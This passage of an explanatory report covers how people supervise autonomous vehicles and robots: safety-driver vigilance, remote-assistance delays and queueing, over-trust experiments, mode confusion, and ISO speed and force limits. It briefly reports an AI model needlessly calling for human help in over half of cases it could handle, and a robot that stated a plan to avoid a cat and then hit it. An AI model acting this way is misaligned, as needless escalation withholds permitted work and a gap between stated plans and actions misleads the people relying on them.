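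Green's objection has some merit, although choosing to stream a show is different from losing attention while trying to watch the road. The driver had completed three weeks of training, knew the route, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award. Uber also had evidence that the problem went beyond one driver. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy. Managers checked the cabin videos infrequently, and usually only after somebody reported a possible offence, so regular checks would probably have caught more.

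About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a simpler tablet let the driver do this alone. The change allowed Uber to run more test cars, but it also removed a second observer whose presence, as the NTSB points out, reminded the driver to do the job properly. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed this driver's videos.

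Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its drivers to expect them, and drivers said they met such people routinely. The company had therefore left a bored human to handle a situation its software couldn't, which is close to a textbook example of Bainbridge's argument.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car, limited the cars to 25 mph, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is still a long time to watch a car drive itself, so the chime and the second person were probably more useful than the break.

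A lawsuit reported in July 2026 alleges that Tesla had a similar problem. Javier Medrano managed the safety operators who rode in Tesla's self-driving test cars in Houston. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* reports his claim that the team grew to 38 operators, although a Tesla director had set a baseline of 15 per manager. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* adds that the cars ran across three shifts and operators allegedly worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week.

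Medrano says a test car hit a member of the public at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. He says he took the emergency call while effectively asleep and gave the operator unsafe advice. Tesla dismissed him a month later. He says the director blamed him for not delegating, and that three people then took over the work.

These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and Medrano is representing himself. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and there appear to be no later reports on the case. If the claims are true, the manager was overstretched by having to audit video and handle incidents, and the operators' alleged hours would also be a hazard.

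A ratio of 15 to one wouldn't have been enough by itself either. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors, about 16 to one, and its managers still rarely looked at the videos. Having someone with the time and the instruction to check matters more than the ratio.

### Advising a robot and driving it from a distance

Many robotaxis now have nobody in the driver's seat. When a car can't proceed or isn't sure how to, it contacts a person elsewhere. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* quotes Waymo as saying that its staff "are not passively monitoring" the cars. This avoids some of the vigilance problem, because people answer questions instead of watching for rare failures. But it works only if the car recognises that it needs help. Uber's system didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would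 have been too late to call anyone.

Remote help comes in two main forms. A remote adviser might confirm that a traffic light is out or suggest a way around a parked lorry, while the car steers and brakes itself. A remote driver controls the car directly. The best recent public data on both come from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, based on answers from seven US companies. Nearly all said their remote staff don't drive the cars. Tesla said its staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph. Markey favours stricter rules, but the report's figures come from the companies.

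Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. The remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and each command takes time to reach the car. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
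|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | not given in the report |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given in the report |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | not given in the report |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | not given in the report |
| Zoox | not given in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | not disclosed | not disclosed |

Tesla's missing delay figure is the most important gap, because Tesla is the company that described remote driving. An adviser helping a stationary car will hardly notice a quarter-second delay next to the time it takes to understand the scene. But advice about a moving scene can be out of date when it arrives. According to the report, no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

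The remote person also sees and hears only what the cameras and microphones capture, and can't lean forward to look past a van. They join partway through the situation, without the understanding that Bainbridge's operators took up to half an hour to build.

All seven companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. It isn't clear whether delay or a poor view misled the assistant, or whether the assistant simply made a mistake. One case can't show how often cars follow bad advice, but there is reason to doubt the companies' assurance, because a car requests help when its software is uncertain, which is also when it is least able to detect a wrong answer.

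None of the companies would tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene, but Waymo has published enough to calculate an upper limit. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride even if none are ever idle. Remote staff therefore can't be driving these cars most of the time, but they could still take two 45-second calls on every ride.

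### How long a robot waits for help

Suppose one supervisor helps ten delivery robots. Each robot calls once every ten minutes on average, and each call takes 45 seconds. The ten robots together make one call a minute, so the supervisor is busy for 45 seconds out of every 60:

U = 10 × 45 / 600 = 0.75

A supervisor who is free a quarter of the time may sound adequate. But calls don't arrive at neat intervals. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before help begins is

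W = 45 × U / (1 − U) = 45 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 135 seconds

The robot then needs another 45 seconds of help, so an average problem lasts three minutes. One call in four gets an immediate answer, and about one in seven waits more than five minutes.

In the model, calls arrive at random and independently of one another, and their lengths vary widely, with many short calls and a few long ones. The supervisor takes calls in order and never takes a break. If every call took exactly 45 seconds, the average wait would fall by half, to 67.5 seconds, which means the occasional long call causes much of the delay.

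The model also uses the same rate of new calls however many robots are waiting. In practice, a robot that is waiting or being helped doesn't make another call, so if four robots in a fleet of ten are in the queue or being helped, only six can add to it. The table compares this simple model with one that counts the ten minutes from the end of a robot's last call.

| Robots per supervisor | Simple model: time busy | Simple model: average wait | Finite fleet: time busy | Finite fleet: average wait |
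|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 27 s | 34% | 15 s |
| 10 | 75% | 135 s | 65% | 51 s |
| 12 | 90% | 405 s | 75% | 75 s |
| 15 | over 100% | grows without limit | 87% | 128 s |

For a small fleet, the finite model is more realistic, so 51 seconds is a better estimate of the wait than 135. But the wait is shorter partly because some of the robots are standing still, which reduces the number of calls. Both waits are too long for an operator to stop a robot that is about to hit someone.

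Needless calls for a human lengthen the wait. Safety training made one small model call for a human in more than half of the cases it could have fixed itself, as described earlier. If excess caution makes each robot call every eight minutes instead of every ten, the average wait in the finite fleet rises from 51 to 71 seconds.

### When every robot calls at once

Sharing supervisors among robots helps with ordinary variation in calls. In the simple model, 20 robots wait an average of 58 seconds when two supervisors answer them from a single queue, compared with 135 seconds when each supervisor looks after a separate group of ten. With 70 supervisors who are each busy 75% of the time, fewer than 2% of calls would have to wait.

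But sharing remote operators among robots doesn't help when many robots meet the same problem at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, which added to congestion on already jammed streets.

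Such a backlog can make a system with almost no delays on a normal day fail within minutes. As a rough example, seventy supervisors handling 45-second calls can answer about 93 a minute. If they normally get 70 calls a minute and a blackout doubles this to 140, the queue grows by about 47 cars a minute. After ten minutes, more than 450 cars are waiting, and the next one to call will wait about five minutes. These call rates are invented, and the true growth would be a little slower because waiting cars don't call again.

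Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars reflected an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software fault. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. Senator Markey's office has since called for a federal investigation and is working on legislation.

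The software and the staffing probably both contributed to the problem. It was cautious for a car to request confirmation, and reasonable if a person could answer immediately. But when thousands of cars followed the same rule during a blackout, they overloaded the people whose answers were needed to make the rule safe.

### Designing for help that arrives late

A robot that may wait a minute or more for help needs a safe state that it can reach and maintain on its own. Several robotaxi companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach a remote assistant in time. The office points out that this assumes the car can pull over unaided. Stopping in place may be dangerous if the robot is in a traffic lane or the doorway of an emergency ward. Pulling over can also injure someone, as in the 2023 Cruise crash, which a later section covers. So the robot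 should ask for help early, while it still has a good place to wait. For example, a hospital robot that is unsure about a crowded corridor should call from the wide lobby before it enters.

Some dangers develop too quickly for a system to ask a human what to do. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, Uber's car should have braked first and left the driver to correct any false alarms.

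Staffing plans should start from the worst plausible hour, such as one during a blackout or network failure, rather than the average hour. Few companies will pay enough people to sit idle all year in case of a blackout, but they can train other staff to help, sort calls by danger rather than order of arrival, and reduce the number of robots on the road when the queue grows. During a surge, one person could also answer a question for the whole fleet, for example by confirming that every light in a district is out. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so staff may have to free certain cars first, which they can't do if their screens show each car as a separate problem.

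Supervisors need practice at handling hard cases. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time on a simulator. This training is hardest to justify for the most reliable robots, but their supervisors may need it most because they get the least practice in ordinary work.

A good alert saves time in the "understand" step of a takeover. If the alert says only "Assistance required", the supervisor has to search several camera views for the problem. The hospital robot could instead send "Stopped outside bay 3. Trolley blocking corridor. Carrying hot water. One person within two metres. Can wait here safely." The supervisor can then judge whether a more urgent call should come first. If clearer alerts cut the average call from 45 seconds to 30, the average wait in the ten-robot fleet falls from 51 seconds to 19, without a second supervisor.

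## Over-trust and confusion about what a robot is doing

A clear alert helps only if the supervisor takes it seriously, which depends partly on how much they trust the robot. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) cites a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Safety depends more directly on reliance, which is what the person does, such as whether they check the robot's work.

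Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a robot matches its reliability on that task. Suppose a hospital robot takes linen to the right room 999 times in 1,000 but identifies patients correctly only 95% of the time. A nurse with calibrated trust lets it deliver linen alone and checks every wristband herself. If she lets it hand out tablets unchecked because its linen rounds have been perfect for a month, she over-trusts it. She distrusts it if she walks beside it on every linen round, which leaves her less time for her patients.

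### The harm from too little trust

Distrust can also be unsafe, because it can lead people to ignore warnings. If a robot gives 100 collision warnings a month and 98 are false, a nurse who ignores them all is right 98% of the time but misses both real ones. Telling her to pay more attention probably won't help for long, because she is right that most of the warnings are false, so the engineers have to reduce the false alarms.

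People who expect false alarms may also weaken the protection itself, as Uber did when it made its test cars wait a second before braking.

Others may refuse to use the robot at all. In interviews for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, one participant rejected anything electronic and said that even a 1% failure rate was unacceptable. The paper links such views to real failures, such as the one at the Sago mine in 2006, when a rescue robot tangled its tether and lost power within the first 40 feet. But a robot that fails 1% of the time could still save lives if the alternative is to send a person into an unstable mine.

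### The robot guide in the smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a well-known experiment on over-trust by Paul Robinette and four colleagues. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. Some volunteers saw the robot enter the wrong room and drive in a circle twice before reaching the right one. For several others, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

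While the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it make mistakes minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller tests of different failures. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit. This means 11 of the 16 people in the smaller tests followed it. Some obeyed even when it directed them towards a dark room with furniture in the way.

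The numbers are small. Thirteen out of thirteen is compatible with a true rate of about 80% among people who have seen the robot fail. That would still be alarming, but there are several possible reasons for it besides over-trust:

- The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had entered by, so it was reasonable to go the other way. This doesn't explain why anyone would head for the dark room.
- The volunteers knew they were in a university study and may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Poston, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Safety Demand Characteristic Influence Human-Robot Interaction?*, note evidence that laboratory settings can distort how safe participants feel. If this is the explanation, the experiment partly measured trust in the experimenters.
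- Robinette's team suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.
- *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a sense of real danger may increase over-trust, and that people may also be shifting responsibility onto the robot.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. Tests on a screen gave different results. In Robinette and colleagues' online maze, self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot guided people badly. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a later virtual evacuation in which a robot offered to lead people all the way to an exit. If the robot had made no earlier mistake, 75% of people followed it, compared with 60% if it had. When a crowd ran the other way, the figures were 45% and under 12%.

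People sitting safely at home may find it easier to reject a bad guide, but a staged emergency in a university building also differs from a real fire. Robinette and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which kind of test is more realistic. *Virtual reality check* compared methods directly and found that people walked about 1.2 metres closer to a physical robot than to one on a screen. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly, although the study was too small to rule out a difference. Questionnaires may therefore miss changes in behaviour that matter for safety.

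*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. This supports the finding that people readily follow a robot when an alarm sounds, but the overall figure doesn't show whether earlier errors by the robot would have made them less willing to follow.

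### What a voice and a human shape add

The evidence that conversation increases reliance is fairly good, though much of it comes from experiments without a robot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with a language model for up to five minutes before giving a final answer. These conversations persuaded them substantially more than static hints did, and more than conversations with other people did. In one case, the model talked a participant out of a correct answer.

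*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* used a physical robot in one experiment and virtual robots in another. Participants made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous evidence, then heard the robot's opinion, which was random. They often changed their minds when it disagreed. More human-like social behaviour raised trust modestly, largely regardless of how human the robot looked.

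The effect of appearance is less clear. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found mixed results for human-like features, with several experiments showing no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. A pleasant manner also does not necessarily hide mistakes. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, older adults liked a robot that was kind and touched them, but their trust fell significantly when it made a medication error, though this protects them only from errors they notice.

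In one task in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, participants could see a brick of the highest possible value, but a humanoid robot indicated one they couldn't see. About 30% took the hidden brick instead. They may have over-trusted the robot or been trying to be kind to it. The result doesn't show that the robot's human shape was the cause.

The idea that a human-like body makes people overestimate a robot's abilities is still largely conjecture. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that appearance sets immediate expectations of intelligence and capability, but this is a design argument, not a measurement. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) discusses the "perceptual belief problem", in which people misjudge what a robot can perceive. For example, a visitor might assume that a humanoid sees whatever its face is pointing at, even if its cameras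 are in its chest. There is little research on such questions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on social and ethical issues.

Fluent speech could mislead people in a similar way. A language model can say "I'll keep clear of your drip" whether or not any sensor has detected the drip. Even a sincere-sounding plan is weak evidence of what a robot will do. In the tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra planned to avoid a cat and then hit it with a door. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that language models often worsen over-trust in robots.

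Some evidence also counts against a general tendency to obey robots. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. But these were written comments, and Wagner warns that evacuees' accounts of their own behaviour often conflict with recordings of their movements. People may also distrust a robot's ethics while trusting its directions to an exit.

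### A pause that looks like a shutdown

A person can judge a robot's reliability correctly and still get hurt because they are wrong about what it is doing at that moment. This mistake is called mode confusion. In the following invented example, a hospital robot is stacking boxes in a storeroom when a nurse comes in for gloves.

| Time | What the robot does | What the nurse believes | What the robot should have signalled |
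|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops its arm halfway to a shelf while the planner waits for a stock list; the motors stay on | It has finished | "Paused. Arm may move", with a light on the arm |
| 5 s | Dims its display to save power | Somebody has switched it off | The same message and light, for as long as the arm can move |
| 8 s | Keeps waiting; a shelf hides the nurse from its camera | It is safe to reach past the arm | "I can't see this side. Keep clear" |
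| 12 s | Receives the list and resumes, trapping her hand against the shelf | It came back on by itself | A request to confirm that the area is clear, then a sound and a display of the arm's path before it moves |

The nurse thought the robot was off, so this was a case of confusion rather than over-trust. A robot that is waiting for data looks the same from the outside as one in a protective stop or one with no power. The same confusion can occur during maintenance, where lockout is meant to prevent it.

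People also read meaning into pauses. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), participants judged a robot arm confident when it paused once and then approached quickly. When it paused repeatedly and retreated slowly, they judged it hesitant, and the word they used most often in their own descriptions was "confused". A delay caused by a slow network can look like confidence, hesitation or confusion.

Mode confusion can also lead people to think a robot is still working when it has stopped. For example, a carer may let go of a patient because they think the robot is still supporting the patient's weight, when it has finished its task and relaxed its grip.

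### Do the remedies work?

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* distinguishes signals about a robot's planned motion from signals about its state, and from attempts to get a person's attention or help. For example, a coloured light strip can show whether a robot is active, while an augmented-reality display can show its path. The storeroom robot needed a state signal most, because the nurse had no reason to check the path of a machine she thought was off.

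*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) provides the best evidence here for intent signals, from two studies of 42 people each. Participants guessed which of six coloured squares an industrial arm would move to. One second before the arm moved, a screen showed eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or no cue. People looked at the target sooner and guessed faster with the eyes than with no cue. Both the eyes and arrows groups slowed down after two trials with wrong cues, but they largely recovered once the cues were correct again.

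The researchers had told these participants what the cues meant and given them a demonstration, which limits how far the result applies to a hospital. In an earlier study without that explanation, the eyes still drew people's attention, but no cue made their guesses faster, and many people didn't notice when the cues were wrong. Hospital visitors are more like the people in the earlier study, so plain words such as "Arm may move" are probably safer than a colour code. The message should also depend on whether the motors have power rather than on the planned movement, because the two can differ, as they did when commercial robots moved without a request.

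General statements about a robot's limits seem to do little to reduce over-trust. The robots in the life-or-death experiments introduced themselves as fallible, and people still deferred to their random advice. Some evacuation volunteers followed the guide robot even after hearing that it had broken down. A specific warning at the right moment, such as "I can't see this side", gives people something to act on, but these experiments didn't test whether it works better. The warning should also be short. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) notes that explanations from language models can be wordy and disrupt the interaction.

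The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette's team as concluding that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. A robot that has the wrong position on its map can't indicate that it is malfunctioning, because its own calculations show it on course.

Restart confirmation addresses the storeroom accident more directly. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) draws 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Its category for control and coordination includes a human authorising restarts after failures. This shows that engineers recognise the need for the step, but not how many injuries it prevents. The main evidence for it is the deaths described earlier, in which machines restarted with someone inside.

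If a delivery robot asked for confirmation whenever someone crossed its path, staff would soon learn to press the button without looking. A sensible compromise is to let the robot resume without confirmation only if its sensors had a clear view of the whole danger area throughout the pause. The storeroom robot didn't have that view, so it should have asked for confirmation.

Experiencing failures can lower excessive trust, at least for a while. Bad guidance lowered trust in the online maze, and in the robot-arm studies trust mostly fell after the wrong cues, then recovered as the arm worked normally. But in the smoke-filled hallway, errors from minutes earlier did not visibly change what people did. Showing staff a fault once during induction is therefore unlikely to be enough. Repeatedly rehearsing the right response, such as checking the wristband or leaving by the marked exit while the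 robot points elsewhere, would probably help more.

Designers also need to be careful with robots' apologies. Robinette and colleagues report that a robot in a virtual emergency repaired people's trust by apologising at the right time. If the fault remains, the apology increases trust without making the robot more reliable.

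## Limits on speed, distance and force near people

Even a robot with a clear view of the danger area has to move while people are around to get much done. Engineers have two main ways to make this acceptable. The robot can keep enough distance to stop before anyone touches it, or it can limit its speed and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. Each method uses a short formula based on assumptions about the person that may be false on a hospital ward.

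### The 2025 standard and the older specification

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who build robots into a workplace. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2011 edition listed both methods but didn't explain how to carry them out. In 2016 a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, provided that guidance with a distance formula and a table of limits for contact with different parts of the body.

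According to its foreword and introduction, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Engineers will still come across the older specification because ANSI's package *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* includes it alongside the 2025 standards.

The distance formula is now in a mandatory annex. The contact limits are in an annex that only gives guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures of contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the limits themselves haven't changed since 2016. (A later section covers the legal status of standards.)

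### Keeping enough distance to stop

The first method, speed and separation monitoring, uses a scanner or camera to track how far the nearest person is from the robot, and the robot slows or stops if they get too close. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes the aim as stopping the robot before an approaching person can touch it. The paper counts the tool and any part attached to it as part of the robot.

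*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the specification's formula for the smallest safe distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person travels before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is an intrusion allowance for a hand or arm that passes the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

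Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
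| Intrusion allowance | chosen for the sensor | 0.20 m |
| Position errors, both together | measured | 0.10 m |
| **Smallest safe distance** | | **1.19 m** |

The braking distance is calculated as if the robot slows down at a constant rate, so that its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses the same simplification.

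More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's movement, which the robot can't control and can only limit by stopping sooner. If the camera system took 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, the robot would need 2.23 metres. With the 0.1-second reaction time, a robot moving at half the speed and braking just as hard would need only 0.79 metres.

When no sensor measures a person's walking speed, engineers by convention assume 1.6 metres per second for distances beyond half a metre and 2.0 metres per second for shorter ones (Bricher and Müller, 2025, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*). A nurse running to an emergency at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres of separation, so a robot set to begin stopping at 1.19 metres would start too late.

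The sum is less certain for robots that have to balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance and where it is in its step, and that it may be walking towards the person. The next section covers how to stop a humanoid.

### Limiting the force of a touch

The second method, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps the force below a limit for each part of the body. Engineers have to convert that limit into a maximum speed, because the robot can control its speed before it hits anyone.

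The specification treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot is one mass (m_R), the body part is the other (m_H), and the flesh is a spring with stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit in four steps:

1. The robot hits the body part at a relative speed v, and the flesh starts to compress.
2. The flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. The force is greatest at that moment.
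3. By then the flesh has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).
4. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting F to the permitted force and solving for v gives the maximum relative speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The quantity μ is the effective mass of the collision. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, because a light object gets pushed out of the way before it can absorb much energy. The limit is the same whether or not the robot then bounces off, since the force has already peaked.

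The masses of the robot and the body part are estimates. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification counts it as 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kilograms, the weight of a whole person, because people can't pull a leg away while standing on it.

The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. Even the mass of the moving parts can be hard to find out. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) tested four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer's figures for joint masses for only one of them.

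The table applies the formula to a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. Zanella and colleagues calculate its mass as 5.545 kilograms with no tool or load. The force limits and stiffnesses come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. The specification adopted the guide's force limits.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit when clamped | 140 N | 140 N |
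| Force limit for a brief, free impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Effective mass of a free collision | 0.54 kg | 4.87 kg |
| **Maximum speed, free impact** | **1.39 m/s** | **0.80 m/s** |
| **Maximum speed, clamped** | **0.22 m/s** | **0.38 m/s** |

A robot arm may move faster near a free hand than near a chest, because the hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside. The hand and chest have the same force limits, but the hand is three times as stiff, which would require a lower speed near the hand if it were as heavy as the chest.

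Zanella and colleagues report higher speeds for both. For the hand, their figures imply about 2.0 metres per second with the same robot mass, which doesn't follow from a limit of 280 newtons. The lower speeds in the table match the published limits.

### A bump or a trap

The arm loses this advantage if the hand is resting on a table, because the hand can't recoil. The flesh then absorbs all of the robot's energy, and the effective mass rises from 0.54 kilograms to the robot's full 5.545. The force limit also halves, because people tolerate a brief blow better than steady pressure. Together these changes cut the permitted speed from 1.39 to 0.22 metres per second, which is lower than the limit for the chest.

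The specification calls a brief impact "transient contact" and clamping "quasi-static contact". It allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the lower limit always applies.

Zanella and colleagues argue that the specification underestimates the danger of clamping. For a trapped hand, the specification lowers the force limit but still uses the mass of a free hand in the formula. That would allow this arm to hit the hand at 0.69 metres per second, about three times the speed that keeps the force within the limit when the hand can't recoil. For the chest, the two approaches nearly agree, at 0.40 and 0.38 metres per second, because a chest is too heavy to recoil much even when it is free.

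The definitions are also a problem. Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification first separates the two kinds of contact by whether the body part can move away, and later also by how long the contact lasts. Many robot arms back off when they sense a collision, so they may trap a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. One published guide treats contact of up to half a second as an impact if the person can withdraw afterwards.

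For the Panda, the speed limit is 1.39 metres per second if the integrator treats this case as a free impact, 0.43 if they use the impact limit but account for the hand being unable to move, and 0.22 if they use the clamping limit. Kirschner and colleagues consider it most realistic to treat the hand as trapped and the contact as brief, which gives 0.43. But that figure depends on the arm backing off every time, so 0.22 is the sensible choice if the retreat isn't a safety function.

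### Why an arm isn't "collaborative" by itself

The Panda is sold as an arm that can work beside people, but its safe speed near a hand changes sixfold depending on whether there is a table behind the hand. The 2025 standard therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot". According to BSI's text, an integrator can design and validate only an application as collaborative, and the application includes the tool, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment.

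Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked at a 2016 safety conference whether a "wimpy" robot would make an acceptable collaborative application if its job was to handle a knife. The blade could injure someone even if the arm's motors were weak.

Under DGUV's guide, integrators identify the likely contacts along the robot's path, measure the worst of them, and measure again after the program or parts change. This is awkward for embodied AI because a robot that runs on a vision-language-action model can take a new path for every request and may pick up objects nobody tested. Integrators could instead limit the speed everywhere the arm can reach and restrict what it may hold, but every task would then be bound by limits set for the worst case.

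### Where the numbers stop protecting

The force limits in the table assume a blunt contact. DGUV's guide also sets pressure limits, and the robot has to meet both. On the back of the hand, the lower of the two clamping limits is 190 newtons per square centimetre. If the corner of a metal part touches only a tenth of a square centimetre, the permitted force falls from 140 newtons to 19, and the Panda's clamped speed falls to about three centimetres per second. According to Kirschner and colleagues, designers following the specification should avoid sharp contact in all cases, even at these lower forces and speeds.

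Neither formula has a term for temperature. The standard's introduction contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, and the bolt is clearly more dangerous although it weighs less. A hospital robot carrying near-boiling water can stay well below every speed and force limit and still scald a patient, so it needs the lid described earlier as well as a speed limit.

A heavy load reduces the speed limit most, proportionally, when somebody is trapped. With three kilograms in its gripper, the Panda would have to slow from 0.80 to 0.67 metres per second for a free impact with the chest, and from 0.22 to 0.17 for a clamped hand. The limit for a free hand would barely change. DGUV advises against large, angular or heavy workpieces in this kind of application, because their inertia normally makes the contact exceed the limits. The formula also doesn't cover the robot dropping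 the load on someone's foot.

The standard does not cover children. It assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, and its pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults. Children are also shorter, so an arm moving at the height of an adult's chest could hit a child's face. For the Panda, the speed limit for the face is about 0.15 metres per second, less than a fifth of the limit for the chest.

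The scope published by ISO (2025) leaves out healthcare, service robots in places open to the public, and the mobility of arms mounted on mobile platforms. The hospital robot used as an example throughout would therefore be excluded on several grounds. Designers can still use the formulas, which are probably better than guesswork, but they can't assume that the limits suit a frail patient with thin skin or a recent operation.

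Some contacts happen because the person is moving. The limit applies to the relative speed of the robot and the person, so somebody who walks chest-first into a motionless Panda at 1.6 metres per second is at twice the limit. A patient who faints and drops 20 centimetres onto the arm hits it at about 2 metres per second. Exceeding the limit doesn't have to mean a serious injury, since people walk into door frames at similar speeds and mostly get a bruise. But stopping the robot doesn't remove the hazard, so designers have to address it through padding, rounded edges and where the arm is parked.

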